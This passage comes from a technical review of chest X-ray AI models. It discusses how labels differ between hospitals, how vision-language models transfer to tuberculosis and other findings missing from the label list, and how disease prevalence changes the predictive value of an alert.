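Comparing models after rescaling can reveal that hospitals label different appearances, but not that one hospital mentions the same appearance less often. For example, the rescaled models from hospitals A and B would flag the same 200 images, although kappa between the two hospitals' reports is only 0.27.

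Transfer varied greatly by finding. It was best for cardiomegaly, oedema and pleural effusion, and reasonable for atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity. Transfer was worst for infiltration, with performance "inverted" between PadChest and ChestX-ray14. One would expect this if radiologists in Alicante and at the NIH used the word "infiltration" for different appearances.

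For pneumonia, the model trained on NIH images did poorly on images from other hospitals. Models trained on the other hospitals' images did poorly on NIH images but well on images from each other's hospitals. This suggests that something about the NIH data is unusual. The label could be the reason, but so could the shortage of positive examples, since only 168 of the 30,805 NIH images in the study were positive for pneumonia.

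A model trained on all the datasets together beat almost every model trained on one, except on pneumonia at the NIH. To test whether pooling had made the model more general, Cohen and colleagues compared three models on each hospital's images: one trained only on that hospital's data, one trained on data from every other hospital, and one trained on data from all of them. They concluded that the pooled model did better because it had seen data from the test hospital. However, adding a hospital to the training data adds both its images and its labels, so this test can't show which helped.

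### Agreement between the models

Cohen and colleagues next measured agreement (kappa) between models trained on different datasets. Models trained on the same data from different seeds had kappas of 0.75 to 0.86, which they took as the upper limit for agreement. Between datasets, agreement was poor for uncommon labels. Some pairs of models disagreed even though both had high AUROCs, and others agreed despite low AUROCs.

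Two accurate models can have low agreement even if they learned the same concept. For example, two models might each detect 90% of positive images and wrongly flag 10% of negative ones, with independent mistakes. If 400 of 1,000 images are positive, kappa between the models is 0.63. If only 20 are positive, kappa falls to 0.12, although the models are just as accurate. Most of the images they flag are then false alarms, and the two models usually raise them on different images. The rarity of a label could therefore explain much of the disagreement about uncommon findings.

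This explanation works less well when two models from different hospitals rank the images alike but both have a low AUROC. That pattern suggests a problem with the test set's labels, although something in the images could also cause both models to err in the same direction.

### Separate weights for each dataset

In their last experiment, they examined the weights of a single network trained on several datasets at once, with a separate output for every combination of dataset and label, 90 in all. Only images from dataset $d$ can change the weights $w_{d,k}$ of its output for label $k$, but all the outputs use the same feature vector $v$. If the NIH and PadChest weights for "mass" were the same, the network would give any image the same score on both outputs.

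The weights for a given label mostly differed greatly between datasets, although those for cardiomegaly and effusion were somewhat similar. Cohen and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between weights for the same label, $\lVert w_{a,k} - w_{b,k} \rVert$. This pushes the network to use one set of weights per label unless separate weights fit the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between datasets. Cohen and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the same features have to lead to different predictions in different datasets.

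Without the penalty, the distances mean little, because the NIH and PadChest weights can differ even if the two hospitals would label every image the same way. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found that networks can recognise a radiograph's source dataset, even among PA views. Suppose one number in the feature vector is 1 for every PadChest image and 0 for every NIH image. The NIH weight on that number then has no effect on any NIH score, so it can take any value, however far from the PadChest weight.

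The penalty should remove such harmless differences, so the differences in weights that remain for five labels may reflect concept shift, but they could also have other causes. If one hospital's masses are mostly large and another's mostly small, different features would be useful for finding them even if both hospitals labelled every mass. Small samples may also matter. The study had 571 images labelled with fibrosis from the NIH and 341 from PadChest, few enough for a network to learn peculiarities of individual patients.

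### Labels or images?

Cohen and colleagues inferred from this that the main obstacle was concept shift. They argued that if only the images had changed, it would be surprising for more than half of the labels to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

But changes in the images can also affect some labels and not others. An enlarged heart has a large outline that stays visible when the scanner changes, whereas a fracture or a nodule may depend on fine detail. Site cues also help predict particular labels. A chest drain helps a model predict pneumothorax, and Zech and colleagues found that the type of X-ray machine could help predict pneumonia. Even a result below 0.5 could come from a cue, if portable machines were associated with the presence of a label at one hospital and its absence at the other. Most of the comparisons between datasets therefore fit either explanation.

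The strongest evidence comes from images for which Cohen and colleagues had two sets of labels. Because the images are the same, scanners and patients can't explain differences between the two sets.

| Images | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Pneumonia: NIH software against the Kaggle radiologist | F1 score of 10% |
| NIH | Opacity: the Kaggle radiologist against Google's panel | F1 score of 73% |
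| NIH | Opacity: the three readers on Google's panel | Unanimous on 90% of images |
| Boston | Fracture: CheXpert labeller against NegBio | 972 positive images against 696 |

The 10% overstates the disagreement about pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues counted every lung opacity in the Kaggle set as pneumonia, which made 32% of those images positive, and two labels with such different frequencies can't have a high F1 score. They also describe the two Boston labellers as consistent because at most 0.6% of definite labels conflict. That figure is small mainly because fractures are rare. The CheXpert labeller marked 40% more fractures than NegBio did from the same reports.

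Different labels for the same images can also change how well a model scores. The NIH model did well on cardiomegaly except on the Boston images with labels from the CheXpert labeller. It did well on nearly the same images with NegBio labels, so the labeller is the likely cause. Cohen and colleagues say the NIH labels also came from NegBio, which may have helped the NIH model match the NegBio labels on the Boston images.

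The pneumothorax results give a similar hint. Models did better on their own hospital's images than on most others, but they also did well on the NIH images that Google's panels had relabelled. Only 72 of those images showed a pneumothorax, though, and by contrast every model did very badly on the 60 fractures in the relabelled set.

Results from Stanford's models also fit the idea that the NIH labels are part of the problem. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight of these models on 420 NIH radiographs with image-derived labels, much as Rajpurkar and colleagues had done. The models again performed well compared with radiologists, even though the images still had all the NIH's site cues. But the models were built to detect atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and effusion, which had all transferred well or reasonably well even in Cohen and colleagues' tests against labels from reports.

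The same-image comparisons show that a label can depend on its source. They don't show how much of a model's drop in performance at another hospital is due to this dependence, and "concept shift over covariate shift" is a stronger conclusion than the experiments support.

The proposal to name an output "NIH Pneumonia" doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a model's score reflects the labels it was trained on, whatever makes the model perform worse elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues suggest showing users the scores of several models and where each model came from. A doctor who saw 0.2 for NIH pneumonia and 0.7 for PadChest pneumonia would know that the models disagreed, but not which to believe. Cohen and colleagues also advise against fine-tuning a model on a hospital's own data, but that advice is disputed.

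### How tightly labels constrain a network

Models trained on the same data can still differ, and any comparison of models from two hospitals needs to allow for how much. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues measured this in July 2026 by training networks on 121,135 radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The networks all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their training task and random seed.

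To compare two networks $f$ and $g$, they took 2,500 other radiographs and found the 10 nearest neighbours of each one, meaning the images whose feature vectors point in the most similar direction. The agreement is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

$$\text{overlap}(f,g) = \frac{1}{2500} \sum_{i=1}^{2500} \frac{|N_f(i) \cap N_g(i)|}{10}$$

Here $N_f(i)$ is the set of neighbours of image $i$ in network $f$. Random neighbours would overlap by 0.004. The table gives the overlap between two small networks that differ only in their seed. The second recipe used 180,300 Boston radiographs and a different training schedule, and covered only three of the tasks.

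| Training task | Main recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 13 findings from the CheXpert list | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| Fill in hidden parts of the image | 0.411 | – |
| Match the output of a slowly updated copy of the network | 0.571 | – |
| Recognise two altered versions of one image | 0.606 | 0.802 |
| Match an image to its report | 0.653 | 0.668 |

Two networks trained on the same labels and images shared at most one neighbour in 10. Yet the label-trained networks were good at finding disease, with an average AUROC of 0.797, second only to the 0.825 of networks trained to match images with reports.

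A likely reason is that the labels constrain only a small part of the feature vector. The loss depends on an image only through its scores for the 13 findings, and each score depends on the feature vector $v$ only through $w_k \cdot v$. If the vector has 1,024 numbers, as in Cohen and colleagues' networks, it can change in at least 1,011 independent directions without changing any score. The random seed can influence an image's position along those directions. Matching an image to its own report, out of all the reports in a batch, requires the network to record much more about the image.

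Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it in the chest X-ray networks. They built an artificial dataset in which they could control how informative the labels were. Small networks trained to predict the labels agreed less than networks trained to reconstruct their input, even when the input completely determined the labels.

Two models can arrange images very differently and still contain much the same information about the listed findings. In another part of the study, the researchers tried to transfer classifiers between 18 public models. For each pairing, they ran 4,096 unlabelled radiographs through both models and fitted a linear map, in effect a table of multipliers, that converts the first model's feature vectors into approximations of the second's. They then applied the second model's classifier to the converted vectors. Across 306 pairings and 14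 findings, the classifiers kept 98.7% of their AUROC on average, so an AUROC of 0.78 would fall to 0.77. They did so even though the models shared only 9% of their neighbours on average.

The figure of 0.987 doesn't apply to the pairs that differed only in their seed. For the networks they had trained themselves, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reported results from a cruder transfer method, which represents each image by its similarity to 1,024 reference radiographs. With this method, pairs of label-trained networks kept about 60% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5. Pairs trained to match reports kept about the same share, although they had ten times as many neighbours in common.

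Two models trained at one hospital with different random seeds can represent images differently, so a difference in representation between two hospitals' models does not show that the hospitals label differently. Cohen and colleagues accounted for variation between seeds when they measured kappa. The high agreement they found is compatible with the low overlap in neighbours, because training constrains the scores much more tightly than the rest of the vector.

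The seed experiment also cannot show that labels differ between sites, because all the label-trained networks in the table learned from one hospital's reports through one labeller. Another part of the study gives more support to the rival explanation. The dataset an image came from explained 48% of the variation in how well the public models agreed about its neighbours, and the findings explained 10%. When view, age and sex were also taken into account, the dataset uniquely explained 14% and the findings 1%. A simple classifier could also identify the scanner's manufacturer from the feature vectors 86% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one.

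A small check in the same paper gives some evidence that labelling differs between datasets. A radiologist judged whether a named finding was present in 480 radiographs from several datasets. This judgement matched the dataset's label on 63% of the NIH images and 86% of the VinDr-CXR images, which were labelled by people who read the images. The same radiologist applied one standard throughout, so a change of reader can't explain the gap, but some of it may come from the NIH images being harder to judge.

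### One model per country

Researchers could measure how much labelling matters by having radiologists from several countries label the same images, then training one model on each country's labels. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of the model trained on country $i$'s labels when tested against country $j$'s labels on new images. Then $A_{jj} - A_{ij}$ is the AUROC lost in country $j$ by training on country $i$'s labels instead of country $j$'s own. Site cues couldn't cause this loss, because every model would be trained on the same images.

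Some of that loss would come from differences between individual radiologists and between random seeds, so the experiment would need two separate panels in each country and several seeds per panel. The loss would be evidence of national habits only if it were larger between countries than between two panels from the same country. Researchers could then have the same panels label images from a second hospital to compare the effect of new labels with the effect of new images.

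However, asking radiologists to fill in a list would miss some differences in what they choose to report. A radiologist who leaves a known pacemaker out of a report may well tick "support devices" on a form. Some of the radiologists would therefore have to write ordinary reports for a colleague, with access to the patient's history. The number of readings would be large but not unrealistic. Three readings of each of VinDr-CXR's 15,000 training images made 45,000 readings, so repeating this in three countries would take 135,000.

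Two small experiments have varied the labels used to train models. Irvin and colleagues trained models on the same images but counted uncertain labels differently for each. Cohen and colleagues trained separate models on the two sets of Boston labels and found fracture images on which the models disagreed. In both experiments, the labels came from the same reports and differed only in how software or the researchers treated those reports.

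Other studies have collected labels from several countries without training a separate model on each country's labels. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Collab-CXR, which comes closest to such an experiment. It has readings by 227 radiologists, 17% of them based in the United States and some recruited from a Vietnamese hospital group. Each read a subset of the same 324 Stanford cases, and five specialists at Mount Sinai in New York read all 324.

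The radiologists gave a probability that each of 104 possible findings and diseases was present. Where it made sense, they also said whether they would treat it or follow it up. Researchers can therefore separate what a radiologist sees from what he or she considers worth acting on, which ordinary labels combine. The experiment also randomised whether the radiologists saw the clinical history, so researchers can measure how the history changes a label.

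Comparing countries would need care because the Vietnamese readers all followed one version of the experiment and were not paid for accuracy, while some readers in the other versions were. The 324 images are also far too few to train a model for each country, as are the 650 Cambridge cases of Fytas and colleagues, but researchers could still use them to test existing models against each group of readers.

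In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists from four countries judged 1,000 radiographs, with three readers for each. Agreement with the majority was lowest for airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.48, and between 0.74 and 0.81 for most other findings. These figures probably overstate agreement, because the readers were accepting or correcting labels that a language model had extracted from the original report, and each reader's own vote counted towards the majority.

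Wei and colleagues did not compare the countries, and their finished benchmark can't be used to do so. They kept only images on which at least two of the three readers fully accepted the suggested labels, then chose 200 of those. This is a sensible way to build a reliable test, but it discards most of the images that might have shown national differences in labelling.

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, came closer to testing each model in each country. They trained Flamingo-CXR to write reports, using radiographs and reports from Boston and five centres in India. They then compared its reports on Indian images with labels by 18 American radiologists. Across six findings, it was about as accurate as one of two other radiologists.

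Tanno and colleagues trained one system on reports from both India and the United States. It did less well on oedema and enlarged cardiomediastinum, which appeared in only 0.19% and 0.15% of the Indian training cases. Indian radiologists may seldom have mentioned these findings, or the patients may seldom have had them. Training a separate model on each country's reports would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The researchers also had 16 radiologists in India judge reports from both countries, but no American radiologists judged the same reports, so we can't tell whether a preference reflected quality or local custom.

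Researchers can also keep the images fixed and rewrite the reports. Jeong, Li and colleagues (September 2026) did this with a language model in *Reporting Practice Matters*, changing features such as the amount of detail, the choice of synonyms or the listing of normal findings. A second step rejected any version that altered the diagnosis or its implications for treatment. Radiologists checked 480 pairs and judged that 98.8% led to the same clinical decisions.

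Jeong and colleagues then scored nine report-writing models against the original and rewritten reports. When they shortened the description of normal findings in the Boston reports, CheXOne rose from third place to first on one of the scoring methods, and Libra fell from first to second. The images and the models' output stayed the same, so only the reporting style could have changed the ranking. Researchers could rewrite training reports in the same way and train one model on each style, but the rewrites would follow a description of how radiologists write and might miss habits that nobody has described.

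VinDr-CXR, a dataset from one country, already has enough images to train separate models on individual readers' labels. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023) found that VinDr-CXR's readers often labelled the same image differently, and attributed this partly to unclear instructions. Three of the 17 readers worked on the same part of the collection, and each marked more than 6,000 images. Training one model per reader on the images all three labelled would show how much the models differ when only the radiologist changes.

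## Tests on diseases missing from the label list

Even if every hospital labelled consolidation the same way, the model in the coughing man's clinic would still have no output for tuberculosis. It could give his radiograph a high score for "no finding" or for a listed finding that looks similar. Some models also have a general abnormality output and could flag the image without naming a cause.

The most dangerous response to an unlisted disease would be a high score for "no finding", because a busy clinic might not look at the image again. Labelling rules can encourage this response. If a Stanford report mentions only a disease outside the CheXpert list, the labeller marks the image as "no finding", and a model learns to do the same. In practice, a radiologist who reports tuberculosis will probably also mention a consolidation or an effusion, so the image won't be labelled "no finding". The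 training labels of the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* avoid the problem another way. If an image's only abnormality is off the list, it gets a zero for all 30 labels, including "normal", so the model at least learns that the image isn't normal.

### Withholding diseases from training

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) shortened CheXpert's label list to test how models handle diseases missing from it. They kept the labels for consolidation, pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and "no disease". They withheld the labels for oedema, atelectasis, pneumothorax, fracture, lung lesion and other pleural findings, and dropped the remaining entries altogether. They trained networks in four ways and tested them on 500 Stanford studies that radiologists had labelled. The table gives the AUROC for telling diseased images from normal ones, grouped by which diseases the images showed.

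| Training images | Training labels | Only withheld diseases | Only listed diseases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All ten | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| All | "No disease" only | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| All | Three diseases and "no disease" | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| None with a withheld disease | Three diseases and "no disease" | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to misclassify unseen diseases as "no disease". That conclusion is strong for an AUROC of 0.937, which means the network still ranked a diseased image above a normal one 94% of the time. They don't report how many diseased images a network would have called normal at a given threshold. The size of the drop in AUROC is also unclear, because the AUROCs differ by 0.020 but the paper's table of differences gives 0.035.

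The network that saw the withheld diseases without their labels performed no worse. However, its "no disease" labels still came from the full CheXpert list, so a radiograph with only a fracture counted as abnormal during training. The labels give no such signal for a disease that was never on the list. The test was also fairly easy because the withheld diseases look similar to the labelled ones. Oedema and atelectasis make the lung paler, much as consolidation does.

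Shi and colleagues also trained small classifiers on 200 labelled studies to detect whether any withheld disease was present. The average AUROC was 0.873 when the classifiers used the networks' feature vectors and 0.860 when they used the networks' final scores. A network therefore keeps some information about diseases it has no output for, but extracting it requires labelled examples. The highest AUROC with feature vectors, 0.879, came from the network trained only to separate normal from abnormal, so the classifiers may mostly have detected that something was wrong.

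In *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2020) built a model whose main output was whether an X-ray was abnormal, and tested whether it would also detect unseen diseases. A general abnormality alert is useful where most patients are healthy. In the coughing man's clinic, where many patients have lung problems, the doctor couldn't use it to decide whose sputum to test.

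### Scoring an image against a phrase

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so a user can ask it about tuberculosis by name. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) built an early one for chest radiographs, CheXzero, which they describe in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. One network turns an image into a feature vector, and another does the same for text. They trained both networks on the radiographs and reports in MIMIC-CXR, in batches of 64 image-report pairs. Each training step moved an image's vector closer to that of its own report and further from those of the other 63.

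To score an image for consolidation, CheXzero compares it with the phrases "consolidation" and "no consolidation". Let $v$ be the image's vector, $u_+$ and $u_-$ the vectors of the two phrases, and $\alpha$ a positive constant that sets the scale. The score is

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha\, u_+ \cdot v}}{e^{\alpha\, u_+ \cdot v} + e^{\alpha\, u_- \cdot v}} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(u_+ - u_-)\cdot v\big)$$

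If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.28 and $\alpha$ is 50, the score is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73. The right-hand side has the same form as an ordinary classifier's score, with $\alpha(u_+ - u_-)$ in place of the weights $w_k$. A vision-language model computes these weights from the user's words instead of learning them from labels, as an ordinary classifier does.

Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero on 39,053 PadChest images with hand-assigned labels. Of the 57 findings with more than 50 cases, 38 had an AUROC of at least 0.70, including six with at least 0.90. The remaining third were below 0.70. On five common findings at Stanford, CheXzero's average AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.931 for the best model trained on labels. These results were impressive in 2022 for a model trained on Boston reports without any PadChest labels.

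CheXzero had no labels for these findings, but its training reports mentioned many of them. Tiu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be expected to detect a condition the reports never mention, and that it may do badly if they describe a condition without using the term in the query. They trained it only on the impression section, where the Boston radiologists often left out enlarged hearts, atelectasis and devices. What radiologists leave out therefore still affects a vision-language model, even though it trains on reports without a labeller.

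Setting the operating threshold also still requires labels. Tiu and colleagues chose CheXzero's thresholds on labelled Stanford images, which they couldn't have done for a disease with no labelled cases.

American radiology reports do mention tuberculosis, but probably not often, and sometimes only to rule it out. A model trained on these reports might learn only that the word goes with abnormal lungs. It would then distinguish tuberculosis from healthy lungs quite well but fail to distinguish it from pneumonia.

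### Healthy and sick controls

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, September 2026) tested four vision-language models on 12,200 radiographs from four datasets with tuberculosis labels. The models received no further training. CheXficient specialises in chest radiographs, MedSigLIP covers several medical specialties, BioMedCLIP learned from figures and captions in biomedical papers, and OpenCLIP learned from general images on the web.

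Two of the datasets, the Montgomery and Shenzhen collections that Rajpurkar and colleagues also used, contain only tuberculosis and normal radiographs. The specialised models did well on both. MedSigLIP's AUROC was 0.976 on Montgomery and 0.907 on Shenzhen, and CheXficient's was 0.969 and 0.950.

A third dataset, TBX11K, also includes patients sick with something other than tuberculosis. Akhtar and colleagues compared the same 200 tuberculosis images first with 800 healthy controls and then with 800 sick controls. In a set of 3,000 VinDr-CXR images, they compared 164 tuberculosis cases with images that showed pneumonia, a lung tumour or no finding.

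| Model | TBX11K: healthy | TBX11K: sick | VinDr-CXR: no finding | VinDr-CXR: pneumonia | VinDr-CXR: lung tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.550 |

On TBX11K, the switch to sick controls lowered the AUROC most for MedSigLIP, by 0.306, and least for OpenCLIP, by 0.075, because OpenCLIP was already close to chance. MedSigLIP's AUROC of 0.331 against pneumonia means that it gave a pneumonia patient a higher tuberculosis score than it gave a tuberculosis patient about two times in three.

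An overall AUROC can hide this almost completely. With the positive cases fixed, AUROC is an average over the controls, so the result for any group of controls follows from the results for the rest. MedSigLIP scored 0.829 against all 2,836 VinDr-CXR images without tuberculosis. Of these, 2,051 had no finding, which leaves 785 with some other abnormality:

$$0.829 = \frac{2051 \times 0.918 + 785 \times A}{2836}, \qquad A \approx 0.60$$

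The same calculation gives 0.70 for CheXficient and 0.54 for BioMedCLIP. A clinic whose patients mostly have abnormal lungs should expect results closer to these than to 0.829.

The three medical models seem to have labelled abnormal X-rays in general as tuberculosis. Akhtar and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, since they did not examine which parts of the images the models used. The wording of the prompts may have contributed. The main set contrasted tuberculosis with phrases such as "a normal chest x-ray without tuberculosis", and a radiograph showing pneumonia is a poor match for "normal". The other four sets also contrasted tuberculosis only with its absence or with a normal radiograph. Prompts that contrasted tuberculosis with pneumonia might have worked better.

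Prompt wording affects the scores. Changing the set of prompts altered the AUROC significantly in 21 of 48 comparisons. On TBX11K, CheXficient scored 0.835 with prompts phrased like a report and 0.622 with prompts stating that tuberculosis "is present" or "is absent".

The reference labels are another weakness, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. The four datasets have no common laboratory standard, and the VinDr-CXR labels are radiologists' impressions of the image. Of the 246 VinDr-CXR images labelled as pneumonia, 210 had no tuberculosis label, so 36 of the 164 tuberculosis images (22%) carried both labels. If radiologists often could not decide between the two diseases, not all of a model's confusion between them should count as error. Some tuberculosis images may also show old, healed disease, although one of the prompts specifies "active tuberculosis". These problems make the exact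 figures doubtful. They are less likely to explain the drop on TBX11K, where both comparisons used the same tuberculosis images, although mistakes in that dataset's sick category could still contribute.

Some of the test images may also have been in the models' training data. CheXficient's training data included VinDr-CXR, so its results on that dataset aren't an external test. The other models' training data is too poorly documented to rule out the same problem. Prior exposure would normally raise a model's scores, yet CheXficient scored only 0.466 against pneumonia.

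### Thresholds and models trained on tuberculosis

For each model, Akhtar and colleagues also chose the threshold that detected 95% of tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied it unchanged to four other image sets. Sensitivity stayed at or above 95% in only four of the 16 tests.

This count makes the loss of sensitivity look worse than it was. Even if a threshold's true sensitivity at a new site were exactly 95%, the measured figure would fall below 95% about half the time by chance. The lowest sensitivity in any test was 85%, and in nine of the 12 failures the confidence interval included 95%.

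The larger problem was false alarms, even in the four tests that met the target. OpenCLIP met it in two of them but flagged nearly everyone, with specificities of 4% and 3%. CheXficient met it on VinDr-CXR but wrongly flagged 209 of 210 patients with pneumonia and all 73 with a lung tumour. Only CheXficient's result on Montgomery looks useful, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 86%, although the controls there were all healthy.

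Training with tuberculosis labels doesn't guarantee better transfer. Akhtar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, on TBX11K with tuberculosis labels and both kinds of controls. Its AUROC, averaged over five random seeds, was 0.999 on other TBX11K images but only 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. MedSigLIP and CheXficient, which weren't trained on labelled tuberculosis cases in this study, scored above 0.90 on both.

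The near-perfect score suggests that the classifier found something in TBX11K that separates the groups more cleanly than the disease does, perhaps a site cue. Akhtar and colleagues did not look for one, but they did search for near-duplicate images across the datasets, remove every candidate and retrain. On the remaining images, the AUROC rose from 0.633 to 0.733 on Shenzhen and from 0.627 to 0.678 on Montgomery. But it fell for two of the five seeds on each dataset, so luck could explain much of the improvement. The experiment covers one small training set and one type of network, so it is poor evidence about the commercial tuberculosis software that some clinics already use.

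### A competition on findings without labels

*CXR-LT 2024* (2025) introduced the task of detecting findings missing from the label list, and the competition's next round, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, made the rules stricter. Teams in the 2026 round had to detect six such findings in Spanish and NIH radiographs: scoliosis (a curved spine), bullae (large air pockets in the lung), goitre (an enlarged thyroid), adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes), osteopenia (thin bones) and infarction (tissue that has died for lack of blood). They could not train on labelled examples of any of these, according to the winning team's paper, *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026). They could use the names of the findings and models trained on reports.

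The organisers ranked teams by average precision, a form of AUPRC. The table compares the winning team's results with random guessing, which would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of positive images.

| Finding | Positive images, of 384 | Average precision, guessing | Average precision, winning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Bulla | 36 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
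| Goitre | 36 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Adenopathy | 25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Osteopenia | 14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The results for bulla and goitre are the most impressive, while the high figure for scoliosis is largely due to how common it was in the test. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so none of the controls were healthy, and the winning team's average AUROC of 0.807 can't have come from detecting general abnormality. But most of the controls had scoliosis, which looks nothing like a bulla or a goitre. Telling tuberculosis from pneumonia is harder, and the competition didn't test any distinction of that kind.

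Good ranking again did not give a usable threshold. At the fixed threshold, the winning entry detected an average of 10% of the positive cases. An early summary, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), credited vision-language training with greatly reducing the usual loss of performance on unseen findings. The organisers' full report calls generalisation to new diseases limited, which fits these results better.

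A finding that is missing from the label list poses a different problem from one that is listed but rare. In the competition's other task, which had labels for 30 findings, average precision mostly fell as findings became rarer, partly because random guessing also scores lower on rarer findings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) used AUROC on ChestX-ray14 and found higher scores for the rarest labels. Three types of network scored 0.73 to 0.76 on the four most common labels and 0.81 to 0.83 on the five rarest, which include hernia, with only 128 training examples. "Infiltration", the most common label, was the hardest. A few hundred labelled cases may therefore be enough for a finding that looks distinctive, but early tuberculosis often doesn't look distinctive.

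### General-purpose models and report writers

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, accept any question about an image, and other systems write a whole report without a label list. Both can give a wider range of answers, but the 2026 evaluations provide little evidence that they recognise regional diseases much better, mainly because most of those evaluations tested common findings.

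A model that discusses tuberculosis fluently may not be using the radiograph. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about Boston radiographs. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, said yes whenever it gave an answer. A text-only version of MedGemma, another medical model, was right 55% of the time, more often than two of the five systems that received the images. On questions where the finding was always present, the text-only model was right 92% of the time because it nearly always answered yes.

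Lotfinia and colleagues then replaced each radiograph with one that had the opposite label, so the correct answer changed too. The three multimodal systems that used the image changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had got right. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. A clinic could run the same check for tuberculosis by swapping in radiographs from patients with pneumonia.

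Commercial models have also had trouble with findings that are on most label lists. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, ChatGPT-5 classified 30% to 50% of the children's pneumothoraces as normal, whichever side of the chest they were on. It missed mainly the subtle ones. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on cardiomegaly, oedema and pleural effusion in CheXpert images.

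Tests across all of radiology show rapid progress. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 70%. Gemini 3 Pro improved further at reading the images, while GPT-5.1 did not do significantly better with the images than without them. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is closer to the problem of unlisted diseases because it consists of difficult cases that separate novices from experts. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 0.51 in what seems to be a later round of that test, compared with 0.45 for trainees and 0.83 for radiologists. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can now do. Neither test isolates chest radiographs or compares tuberculosis with similar diseases.

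Systems that write reports still leave out much of what radiologists consider significant. *RadMatch* (2026) compared reports from ten such systems with radiologists' reports, finding by finding. The best included about 49% of the significant findings in MIMIC-CXR and 60% in a collection of mostly normal studies from Indiana. On MIMIC-CXR, the best system averaged 2.08 significant errors per report, hardly fewer than the 2.11 for a fixed template.

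Researchers may still use a fixed label list to score these systems. Many studies run both the generated report and the original through CheXbert, a labeller that uses the 14 CheXpert entries. *Ran Score* (2026) notes that such a narrow list may miss rare or finely described findings. A system could then omit tuberculosis from every report without lowering its score. When *Ran Score* gave rare findings the same weight as common ones, the systems it tested performed poorly.

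Some developers have returned to fixed outputs for rare findings. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a separate classifier. Its developers tested it on five acute conditions in 1,047 radiographs, with each condition present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the images. They argue that models that only generate text are trained on too few examples of rare conditions to learn their appearance reliably. However, the classifier can help only with conditions that someone has chosen and labelled.

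## How prevalence changes the value of an alert

Suppose the coughing man's clinic gets a model that does have an output for tuberculosis, and the model raises an alert. The chance that the alert is correct depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity, and on the disease's prevalence, the share of the clinic's patients who have it.

Write $\pi$ for the prevalence, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. A share $Se\,\pi$ of all patients have the disease and trigger an alert. A share $(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$ don't have it and trigger one anyway. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

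$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, used on 1,000 patients in each of two invented places.

| | Specialist hospital | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 1% |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 9 |
| False alerts | 80 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 69% | 8% |

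The predictive value falls because the clinic has so few cases to find, while the number of false alerts is nearly the same in both places. The model would need a specificity of 99.1% for half of its alerts at the clinic to be correct at the same sensitivity.

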